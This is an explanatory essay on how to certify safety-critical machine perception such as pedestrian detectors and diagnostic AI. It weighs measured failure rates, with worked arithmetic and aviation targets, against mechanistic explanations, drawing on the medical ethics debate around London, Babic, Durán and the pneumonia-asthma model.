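# Measured failure rates and mechanistic explanation as grounds for trusting safety-critical machine perception

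## What is being certified, and what counts as an explanation

Machine perception turns measurements from cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser) or medical scanners into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead", "runway in sight" or "tumour in the left lung". A perception system consists of the sensors and the software. The software is now usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of numerical settings, which a computer adjusts on example data until the outputs match the labels that people gave the examples. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, defines an engineered system as safety-critical if its failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Perception systems in cars, aircraft and clinics often meet that definition, so someone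 has to judge whether each one is safe enough to use.

The example throughout is a pedestrian detector in a car. A camera behind the windscreen takes many images, called frames, each second. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian", "car") and a score. Other software links the boxes from frame to frame into tracks, and a planner uses the tracks to choose the car's speed and path. To train the detector, people drew a box around every pedestrian in a large collection of street images.

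Such a detector will make mistakes, and the National Academies list the reasons. Distance, darkness, rain and fog make the image ambiguous. The training images leave gaps, the people who drew the boxes made errors, and training favours common cases over rare ones. A network can also rely on an irrelevant feature, such as the snow in the background that one network used to distinguish bears from dogs. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the detector fails to report a pedestrian, and a false positive occurs when it reports one who is not there.

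### From a missed box to a collision

Developers usually rate a detector on a test set, labelled images they kept out of training. They compute its recall (the share of real objects it found) and its precision (the share of its reports that were correct). Both figures depend on a convention about what counts as finding an object. A common one, which *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes, divides the area that the reported box and the true box share by the total area they cover together. The result must reach 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a car. With a lower threshold, the same detector misses fewer objects on the same images.

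Neither precision nor recall takes account of an error's consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a real street scene in which the detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, giving it a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 56 percent. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have killed, and the scene scores zero on the paper's own safety metric.

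Most misses are much less serious than that. For each of three detection systems, Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid each vehicle the system missed. Between 70 and 84 percent of the misses required no more than comfortable braking. The figures cover only cars and trucks, and may well differ for pedestrians. The remaining 16 to 30 percent overstates how many misses required harder braking, because the method included many vehicles that were never in the car's path.

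The mix of images matters as much as the scoring. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. On a test set with 5 percent night images, it misses about 0.06 percent of pedestrians. In a taxi that encounters 30 percent of its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 0.3 percent, five times as many. The operational profile is the frequency of each kind of input in real use, and the operating domain is the set of conditions for which a system has approval (places, weather, speeds, patient groups). Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use. The National Academies give the example of a network trained on scans from a university hospital, then installed in one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

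Even a miss on the road need not hurt anyone. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 frames out of 60 has failed at all, and proposes to count only those errors that could lead to a crash. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, turned this idea into a formula. They call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car either skips an emergency manoeuvre it needed or performs one it did not need. They call a traffic situation dangerous only if such an error would then cause a collision. The collision rate is

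λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

where λ₁ is the rate of errors that overstate the danger, λ₂ the rate of errors that understate it, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the car is in a situation where an error of that kind causes a crash. If the detector produces one safety-relevant miss in 10,000 hours, and the car spends 1 percent of its time where such a miss ends in a collision, misses cause one collision per million hours. False alarms belong in the sum because a car that brakes hard for a phantom can be hit from behind.

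The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. This is doubtful for pedestrians, since a dark, wet street makes both more likely. The product of the averages is then too low. Oboril and colleagues partly account for this by computing the product separately for each road type and speed range.

A regulator therefore certifies a vehicle in an operating domain, and the detector is one part of that vehicle. The vehicle may also carry a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system in use and rejects its output or triggers a fallback. For instance, a radar might apply the brakes when it detects an obstacle that the camera software has missed. A monitor helps as long as it does not fail together with the system it checks. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components or vehicles fail together because they share a fault or a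 condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) warns that the independence assumed in safety calculations "may not exist in the practical sense", and calls for specific studies of it.

### Units

A failure rate is how often a system fails in a way that matters for safety, and it means little until the failure and the unit of exposure are defined. For ordinary human driving, Oboril and colleagues give a rate of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, Weast gives one injury accident per 50,000 hours, and a figure discussed below gives about one death per 1.8 million hours.

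Multiplying a rate per decision by decisions per hour gives a rate per hour, and dividing that by average speed gives a rate per mile. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) estimates that Americans drove 2.95 trillion miles in 96 billion hours in 2024, or about 31 miles per hour. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put that year's death rate at 1.19 per 100 million miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At 31 miles per hour, this is 3.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Dividing the year's 39,254 deaths directly by the survey's hours gives 4.1, because the regulator's rate uses a larger estimate of total mileage. Differences of this size are normal in this field and small compared with the factors of ten and a hundred discussed below.

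Fleet size changes how an accident rate looks to the public. One accident per million hours is twenty times better than the rate for Weast's human driver, but a million such cars driving at once would average one accident an hour. In a clinic, failures are naturally counted per patient or per scan, and a miss is a tumour the software did not detect.

Testing gives a confidence bound on the true failure rate, which can't be observed directly. The bound is a limit on the rate, computed by a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time. Showing that the rate is lower takes more testing.

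### How good would the detector have to be?

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Lala, 2021), a set of slides from a working group on dependable computing, derives a benchmark for machine perception from the death rate of human drivers. In its scenario, a car must decide whether a shape in the road is a plastic bag it can drive through or a human being. By Lala's figure, human drivers in the United States cause 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. If a car faces 10 safety-critical decisions an hour, as on a clear motorway by day, it must make at most one fatal miss in 18 million decisions to match that record. In city traffic, at night or in snow, Lala assumes 100 such decisions an hour, and the limit becomes one in 182 million.

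Lala compared this benchmark with the miss rate then considered excellent for most machine-learning algorithms, 0.01 to 0.1 percent. That is one miss in every 1,000 to 10,000, which is 1,800 to 180,000 times worse than the benchmark. The figure dates from 2021 and describes algorithms in general, so it doesn't show how well the best detectors of 2026 perform. It is also easy to mistake for an accident rate. At 100 decisions an hour and a 0.1 percent miss rate, a car would kill someone every ten hours if every miss were fatal.

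The assumptions are easier to see with the benchmark written out in full. Let D be human-caused deaths per hour, s the share of those deaths that the perception system may account for, n the number of critical decisions per hour, and k the chance that a miss at such a decision kills someone. The highest acceptable miss rate per decision is then

m = (D × s) ÷ (n × k)

Lala sets both s and k to 1. The table changes one quantity at a time.

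| Case | Decisions per hour | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lala, good conditions | 10 | 1 in 18 million |
| Lala, difficult conditions | 100 | 1 in 182 million |
| One critical decision every three seconds | 1,200 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Difficult conditions, one miss in 100 kills | 100 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Difficult conditions, half of deaths come from perception | 100 | 1 in 364 million |
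| Difficult conditions, 4.1 deaths per 10 million hours | 100 | 1 in 244 million |

Assuming that every miss kills makes the benchmark too strict. Pedestrians step back, the detector may find them in the next frame, and a slow impact injures more often than it kills. If one critical miss in a hundred is fatal, the detector can miss a hundred times as often for the same number of deaths. But most of the other ninety-nine misses still matter to the people involved, and a regulator who counts injuries as well as deaths will allow fewer misses than that.

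Lala notes that the assumption that all road deaths come from failures of perception works in the opposite direction. Many deaths have other causes, such as speeding or drunk driving, and a machine that only has to see as well as a human driver should be allowed only the share of deaths that perception failures cause. Comparing whole vehicles instead gives a similar result, because planning errors and worn brakes will account for part of the total.

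The division gives the right average even if misses are not independent, but clustering changes how much harm a single miss does. Kaul and colleagues show a detector that failed to find a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames a second, that is about 160 misses in one event. A run of linked misses causes at most one collision, so counting each miss as a potential death overstates the harm. But the run also removes the chance to detect the vehicle in the next frame, which is what makes an isolated miss harmless, so k rises. Across a fleet, a fault that every car shares can concentrate a year's expected deaths in one foggy morning without changing the average.

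The number of critical decisions is the least certain input. Lala concedes that in hard conditions drivers probably make one every few seconds, which would tighten the limit more than tenfold. The death rate has also fallen, to 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The benchmark is best read as a rough range, between one in a million and one in a billion, rather than as a pass mark.

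### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known target. Under the FAA's guidance, a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. British regulators derived the number for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents as one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one per billion hours.

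The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA adds that meeting the target is not enough by itself if experience shows that the failure can happen, and that no single failure, however improbable, may lead to catastrophe.

People who compare machine learning with aviation often leave out the units. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the committee behind the 2025 report, contrasts the 95 or 97 percent performance that satisfies machine-learning researchers with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers want. The gap is real, but the first figure is usually measured per image or object, while aviation's is measured per flight hour. At 100 critical decisions an hour, a detector that had to meet the aviation target alone could make at most one catastrophic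 miss per 100 billion decisions, though no aircraft designer would rely so heavily on one component.

### Three things called an explanation

An assessor of conventional software has more than a failure rate to go on, because engineers write down what the program must do and check the code against those requirements. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that engineers can't do this for a trained detector because nobody knows how to write the requirements for recognising a person. Koopman imagines a team that trains its car on colleagues in orange safety shirts. The network may have learned to detect arms and legs or just orange shirts, and either would score equally well on the team's own test images. Anyone who inspects the network finds only numbers. Such a model is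 opaque, meaning that people can observe its outputs but can't describe its internal workings in terms that predict its behaviour.

A mechanistic explanation would settle the question about the shirts. It describes what the network's internal parts represent and how they combine to cause the output. With this explanation, an engineer could identify the parts that respond to orange cloth, switch them off, and show that the detector no longer finds the people in the pictures. The engineer could also predict that the detector would miss a pedestrian in a grey coat, even if no test had yet produced that failure.

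A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output and is usually a heatmap of the pixels the output seems to depend on. For Koopman's detector, the heatmap might highlight the chest, which would be equally consistent with detecting torsos and detecting shirts. Heatmaps are easy to produce and work on almost any network, but they may not match what the network computed.

The remaining option is to build a model that people can read from the start. A designer could have one stage detect a head, a torso and legs, and a second stage add up the detections with weights that anyone can inspect. Anyone could then see whether colour carried weight in the sum. With camera images, the first stage is usually unreadable, because it still needs a network to find the head among the pixels, and that network is as opaque as the one it replaced.

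Some people think a low enough measured failure rate justifies putting an opaque detector on the road, while others first require a mechanistic explanation of the detector. A third camp wants to combine test results with whatever explanation is available in a single safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

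## The view that a measured failure rate is enough

People who would accept a measured failure rate on its own take most of their arguments from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. He was answering critics who think a doctor should not rely on a diagnostic system unless it can justify its conclusions, as a human specialist would.

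### London's argument

The demand for a justification makes sense in structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate the result within a useful margin. London denies that medicine is such a field. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, because patients who took it got better. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century on the same grounds, and the reason it works is still uncertain.

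London then argues that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. A theory about how cancer drugs act led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, and trials disproved that theory too. Researchers who gave large doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer had to stop the trial early because the treated group had more cancer and more deaths.

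London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible account of why something should work. The same then holds for software. Suppose an opaque model misses 5 cancers in 100 and a readable one misses 8. In a screening programme with 1,000 cancer cases a year, the readable model would miss 30 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for such losses.

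London thinks a good score on one test set is not enough. Regulators should approve a system only for the task on which its developers have validated it. The developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. Before clinics adopt it, a trial should compare it with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue after adoption. London also thinks readable models create a separate risk, because people who can see a model's associations may mistake them for causes and use the model for tasks that nobody has tested.

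But London's medical cases are about theories of the human body, while a mechanistic explanation of a pedestrian detector is a theory about a machine. Engineers can check such a theory far more easily, because they can alter the network and rerun it on the same image as often as they like. The medical cases are a good reason to distrust an untested explanation, but a weaker reason to do without one that has survived this kind of test.

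### Drivers and radiologists are opaque too

London thinks clinical judgement is no easier to inspect than software. When a patient differs from the people in the published trials, the doctor weighs age, sex and other illnesses by association, which colleagues cannot see. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites work by the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who add that people are often wrong about their own reasoning and make up reasons afterwards. A radiologist can point to a shadow on the scan, but that may not be what prompted the diagnosis. Licensing authorities assess learner drivers by watching them drive, without examining how their brains tell a child from an object.

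Hatherley and colleagues accept this as a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems altogether, but they add that it leaves open whether a readable system would be better.

The comparison with drivers also leaves out how much an examiner already knows about people. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in an orange shirt will stop for one in a grey coat, because human eyes and brains all work in much the same way. A short driving test is informative only because the examiner can assume this. A car using Koopman's orange-shirt detector could pass the same test and then hit the person in grey. A network therefore needs far more testing than a person to justify the same confidence. Every copy of a network also has the same blind spot, whereas a radiologist's blind spot affects only that radiologist's patients.

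### The case against requiring explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued against requiring medical software to explain its outputs, as lawmakers had begun to move towards doing. They criticise post-hoc explanations, for which a developer keeps the opaque model for the diagnosis and trains a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. The doctor sees the simpler model's reasons. The imitation has to be imperfect, or the developer could use the simpler model instead of the original. The reasons the doctor sees therefore need not be the ones that produced the diagnosis, and the doctor gains what they call "ersatz understanding".

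They also describe drawbacks of relying on explanations. Changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for nearly the same image, and a simple explanation can make doctors overconfident. Regulators who approve only models that a simpler one can imitate well exclude the most complex models, which may be the most accurate on images and genetic data. DHInsights (2026), a health technology outlet, reported on a newer experiment in *Nature Medicine*, in which primary care doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help. In some situations, adding an explanation to the prediction did more harm than good, possibly because explanations are too persuasive.

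Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs in the hands of its intended users and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical software to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug and prescribe it because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and other experts use it.

This argument counts against a rule that present techniques could meet only with imitations, and against the heatmaps discussed in a later section. It does not apply to a mechanistic explanation, which by definition describes what the model itself computes.

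### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have given the view a more general basis. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Someone who reads a reliable thermometer, for example, is justified in believing its reading without knowing any physics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called the result computational reliabilism.

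Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, brought it to medicine. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm:

- comparison of its results with known solutions and with experimental data;
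- checks on whether a result reflects the real system or only a simplification in the model;
- the record of success and failure of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation cannot replace such evidence. To make an opaque algorithm transparent, a developer adds a second program that shows how the first one works. But users need a reason to believe what the second program shows, and if it is also opaque, they have the same problem with it as with the first. This objection applies to an automatic explainer that users must take on trust, but it is weaker against an explanation that engineers have tested on the network itself.

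Two features of the theory limit its use for certifying cars or aircraft. It requires an algorithm to be right "most of the time", which may be enough to justify a belief but does not specify how rare errors must be. A detector that finds 999 pedestrians in 1,000 meets this standard, but it is thousands of times too unreliable by Lala's benchmark. Someone still has to choose the acceptable error rate on other grounds. Durán and Jongsma also say that a justified belief does not settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, two doctors who accept the prediction can both claim to put safety first, even if one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

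In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán moves further from the idea that a measured rate is enough, defining reliability as an algorithm's tendency to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including those it has not yet processed. Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that the network had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that its outputs justify calling anyone a criminal, because no theory of crime connects criminality to the shape of a face. On this account, good test results, a basis in established knowledge and scrutiny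 by other experts are all necessary.

Even reliabilists have not settled how far test results can replace other kinds of support. Durán and several co-authors write in *From understanding to justifying*, a paper on forensic evidence, that belief in an output may be justified without one kind of support if the others are strong. The lack of a theory matters less for detecting pedestrians than for judging criminality from faces. People who look at a street image can usually agree on whether someone is standing there, but no photograph can confirm that someone is a criminal, because that is a legal and social category.

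### The asthma model

The most cited case against relying on test results comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one set of patients, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors. A third method produced written rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

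The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Hospitals relying on a model that rated these patients as low risk could have sent them home. The team inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use it on patients.

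The researchers could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else it might have learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have known. The project chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but had a visible weight for it that anyone could change.

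London replies that the model accurately predicted who dies under standard care. In London's view, it would have been wrong only for a different task, deciding who needs care, and the remedy is to validate each system on the decision it will support. Caruana (2022) concedes part of this in a set of slides, describing the original model as correct for an insurer's purposes but in need of repair before it is used to guide treatment.

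The reply holds for failure rates measured in use. It does not hold for rates measured on the ordinary test set, because the asthma patients in that set had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, and four million more of them would have confirmed the error. A trial would have to count deaths among people whom doctors admitted or sent home on the model's advice, and even that could miss the problem. Suppose 10 percent of patients die under existing practice, and one patient in twenty has asthma. If the model cuts the death rate to 9 percent for everyone else but doubles it to 20 percent for asthma patients, the overall rate falls to 9.55 percent and the trial looks like a success. To see the harm, someone has to count the asthma patients separately, and they would do that only if they already suspected that asthma mattered. In the pneumonia project, that suspicion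 came from reading a model.

Testing can find such harm when people know which groups to compare. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) describes how researchers used large, detailed data sets to discover that a proprietary algorithm was biased against Black patients, without seeing inside it. Health insurers had applied the algorithm to millions of Americans. Yoon and colleagues think that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the researchers' work much easier.

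Making the model readable also sacrificed very little accuracy in the pneumonia case. A later readable model by Caruana and colleagues scored 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and the old neural network had scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data. London's charge of prejudice does not apply where the readable model is about as good. But that model used 46 named facts about each patient, such as age and heart rate. A camera image consists of pixels that mean nothing individually, and Babic and colleagues expect readable models to lose the most accuracy on inputs of that kind.

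A pedestrian detector is also less prone to this error, because whether a person is in the image does not depend on what the driver did next. The risk returns if a company trains a network to predict danger from crash records. Drivers slow down outside schools, so the records may show few collisions there, and the network could learn that school gates are safe places to drive fast.

### Trials and test sets

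The asthma case points to a gap in the analogy with drugs. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so on average the groups differ only in the treatment. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, we can conclude that the treatment caused the difference without knowing the mechanism. A test set only samples past cases, and cannot show what will happen once people act on the model's outputs.

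More data of the same sort does not help. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Rich Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. All such patients in its records received aspirin, so no model can learn from those records how much the aspirin reduces their risk.

Better accuracy may also fail to benefit patients. Hatherley and colleagues point to evidence that experts tend to reject advice from algorithms they find opaque, even after watching them perform well. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of every 100 tumours that doctors would otherwise miss, and doctors act on 70 percent of its alerts. They would then treat 63 of those tumours. With a readable model that detects 80, and whose alerts they follow 90 percent of the time, they would treat 72. Hatherley and colleagues therefore suggest that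 a preference for accurate but opaque systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference.

London can accept nearly all of this, and so can Babic and colleagues, since both ask for trials that measure results in practice, and such a trial would show that the readable model performs better. The randomised Swedish study of AI-supported mammography discussed below shows that these trials are feasible, but they were far from routine when the argument was being developed. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most machine-learning medical devices as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. The comparison with aspirin and lithium does not support trusting a system that has passed only a test on stored images.

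In a car, the planner acts on every report from the detector, so no one can disregard a report as a sceptical doctor might. Representative images with correct labels are enough to test whether the detector finds pedestrians, without randomisation. Whether it reduces deaths is a causal question, which a fleet operator could test by installing new software in half its cars at random. However, fatal collisions are so rare that the fleet would have to drive enormous distances before a difference appeared.

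### Are patients owed reasons?

Some critics would object to an opaque system however well it performed. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that a medical decision must be justifiable to the patient, meaning that it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. An opaque system that recommends surgery gives no rationale, so a patient who cares more about avoiding pain than about living longer cannot tell whether the recommendation suits them.

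Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is a lack of choice. A system could list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects, and the doctor could discuss them with the patient. The doctor would have to explain what each option means for that patient, but not how the algorithm works. Doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves hold that making the algorithm transparent does not solve their problem, since patients would learn nothing about whether a treatment fits their values from a description of a network's internal parts. Their objection therefore gives little support to those who want a mechanistic explanation first.

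Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, grant that simpler explanations do not fully solve the problem of opacity, but consider them a useful way of addressing it.

Babic and colleagues make one exception to their view. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would require a readable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A patient who is refused has a claim to know the rule and to know that the hospital fixed it in advance.

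Responsibility for mistakes is a further difficulty. Yoon and colleagues imagine a well-validated model that mistakes COVID-19 for a common cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who could see the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway deserves more blame than one who couldn't see the reasoning. When a model is opaque, therefore, less of the responsibility falls on the doctor and more on the people who built and tested the model.

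Unlike these patients, a pedestrian has neither asked for the detector's services nor agreed to its risks. Before a collision, a pedestrian could fairly demand to know why the risk is acceptable, and a demonstrated failure rate well below that of human drivers is a good answer. It is a poor answer for wheelchair users if the detector misses them more often than other people, because the low average is then achieved partly by leaving them at greater risk. After a collision, the family will want to know why the car did not detect this person, and they cannot learn that from a failure rate. The operator needs to know too, because every other car in the fleet runs the same network.

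## The view that the mechanism must be understood first

People who require a mechanistic explanation before deployment want the operator to know, before the first collision, which pedestrians a detector will miss. Engineers can work this out if they know what makes the detector report a pedestrian, but if they know only how often it missed one in testing, they have to wait for accidents to find out. Much of the support for this view comes from aviation, where test results are only part of what a regulator examines.

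### How aircraft software wins approval

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that people design the parts of an aeroplane, such as its wings and wheels, for clear roles, which makes it easier to check that the whole is safe. But training adjusts all of a neural network's parts together and leaves no description of what each one does. Dreyer and colleagues want engineers to be able to validate a network part by part, as they do an aircraft.

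Aircraft software gets similar treatment under DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the process under the earlier version, DO-178B, which DO-178C expands on. Engineers start with the whole aircraft, list the ways each function could fail, and work down through the aircraft's systems to each piece of software. They write requirements for that software and must show that the code meets them. If a failure could be catastrophic, they must satisfy 66 objectives, which cover plans, reviews, tests and the tracing of each requirement to the code. The number drops to 28 if a failure would be minor.

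Under DO-178C, engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure which branches of the code the tests exercised. If a branch never runs, either the requirements leave something out or the program contains something that nobody asked for. The tests therefore also check whether the engineers understand their own program. DO-178C also lets a company replace some tests with mathematical proofs about the code. Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault Aviation both saved money by doing so.

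Nearly all of this is missing for a neural network, and developers often just measure its performance on a test set. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue that such testing can't be enough for an aircraft. They cite DO-178C, under which testing is one part of verification and cannot by itself show that errors are absent.

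It is not obvious why evidence of correctness should support a low failure rate. The FAA states its targets as failures per flight hour, but the software standard has no rates in it. It simply demands more evidence of correctness where the target is stricter. Rushby's solution, which builds on work by other researchers, is to treat this evidence as raising the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Then

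P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and typically use random testing to show that the second is below one in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves one in a billion, and roughly guesses that recent aircraft software fails once in 10 million hours, or more often. The heavy testing of every aircraft could account for a factor of 1,000, which leaves a factor of 10,000 for the work on correctness.

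These are guesses, but they show what a regulator gives up by relying on testing alone. A pedestrian detector earns no credit for the first factor because nobody can write full requirements for it, so testing has to supply all the evidence.

### Wear and design faults

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out. Identical brake hoses burst at unpredictable times, but a manufacturer who tests enough of them can state how many will burst per million hours. Duplicating a part also reduces the risk of total failure. If each of two hoses has a one in 1,000 chance of bursting on a journey, and they burst independently, the chance that both will burst is one in a million.

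Software fails because of design faults, not wear, and it fails every time the triggering input appears. Engineers call this a systematic failure, as opposed to a random one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), whose contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, points out that data, rather than written instructions, essentially determine how a learned component behaves. A detector can therefore acquire a design fault from its training data without any programmer writing it in. If the training images contained too few grey coats, for example, the detector may ignore grey coats every time.

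As with day and night driving, the miss rate then depends on the mix of inputs. In general it is

r = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

where q is how often each kind of input turns up and m is the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in it. The m values belong to the detector and the q values belong to the street. Suppose the detector misses everyone who holds an open umbrella at night and nobody else. If that is one pedestrian in 100,000 in a dry city and one in 2,000 in a wet one, the same software has a miss rate fifty times higher in the wet city. Installing a second copy of the detector would make no difference, since it would miss the same people.

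Supporters of the mechanism view conclude that a detector has no failure rate of its own, only a rate for a particular stream of inputs. They are right, but this weakens the case for relying on measured rates less than it may seem. People with umbrellas arrive unpredictably, so the detector does have a real failure rate for a fixed operational profile, and nuclear regulators test software statistically on that basis. The failure rate of brake hoses also depends on conditions such as heat and pressure. The important difference is that engineers know heat and pressure matter to a hose and can test it at the extremes of both, but they have no comparable list of conditions for the detector.

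### Which changes matter

A measured failure rate applies to the conditions of the test, and every later use differs from those conditions in many ways. For example, the manufacturer changes camera suppliers, trees lose their leaves, or pedestrians start wearing winter coats. Most of these changes are harmless, but anyone who applies the failure rate to the new conditions must judge that all of them are, and needs a reason for that judgement. New tests can provide one only for conditions that have already occurred or that someone can stage. For any others, the judgement depends on knowing what the detector responds to.

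Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, repeat an example about a model that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, and some of those symptoms become less common. Doctors who know that the model relies on loss of smell can expect it to miss more cases once a variant stops causing that symptom, while those who know only its past accuracy won't find out until it has misdiagnosed patients.

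In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mainly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms. Two models can give the same output on every test while one uses a robust feature and the other a shortcut. They think mechanistic analysis is most necessary when a guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs, or when someone has to show that a model lacks some capability. By the same reasoning, although tests can reveal a detector's blind spots, they can't prove that it has none.

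Ratti and Zuchowski themselves think medicine offers a way to manage the problem without examining the model's internal workings. A series of drug trials establishes whether a drug works, and at what doses, for which kinds of patient and under what other conditions. A doctor can then compare a new patient with that record. Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar record for software, covering the training data, equipment, intended users and performance measures. A hospital could check whether its own conditions fall within the recorded limits. Data from several hospitals and makes of scanner would give it more reason to believe that the model had learned something stable.

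This works if the record lists the conditions that matter. A record for Koopman's orange-shirt detector might list the city, weather, camera and time of day, but omit clothing because nobody thought of it. The detector could then fail at a new site that matched the record on every item. Drug researchers choose what to record partly from what they know about the body. They check kidney function, for example, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood. So the comparison with trials still depends on some of the causal knowledge it was supposed to make unnecessary.

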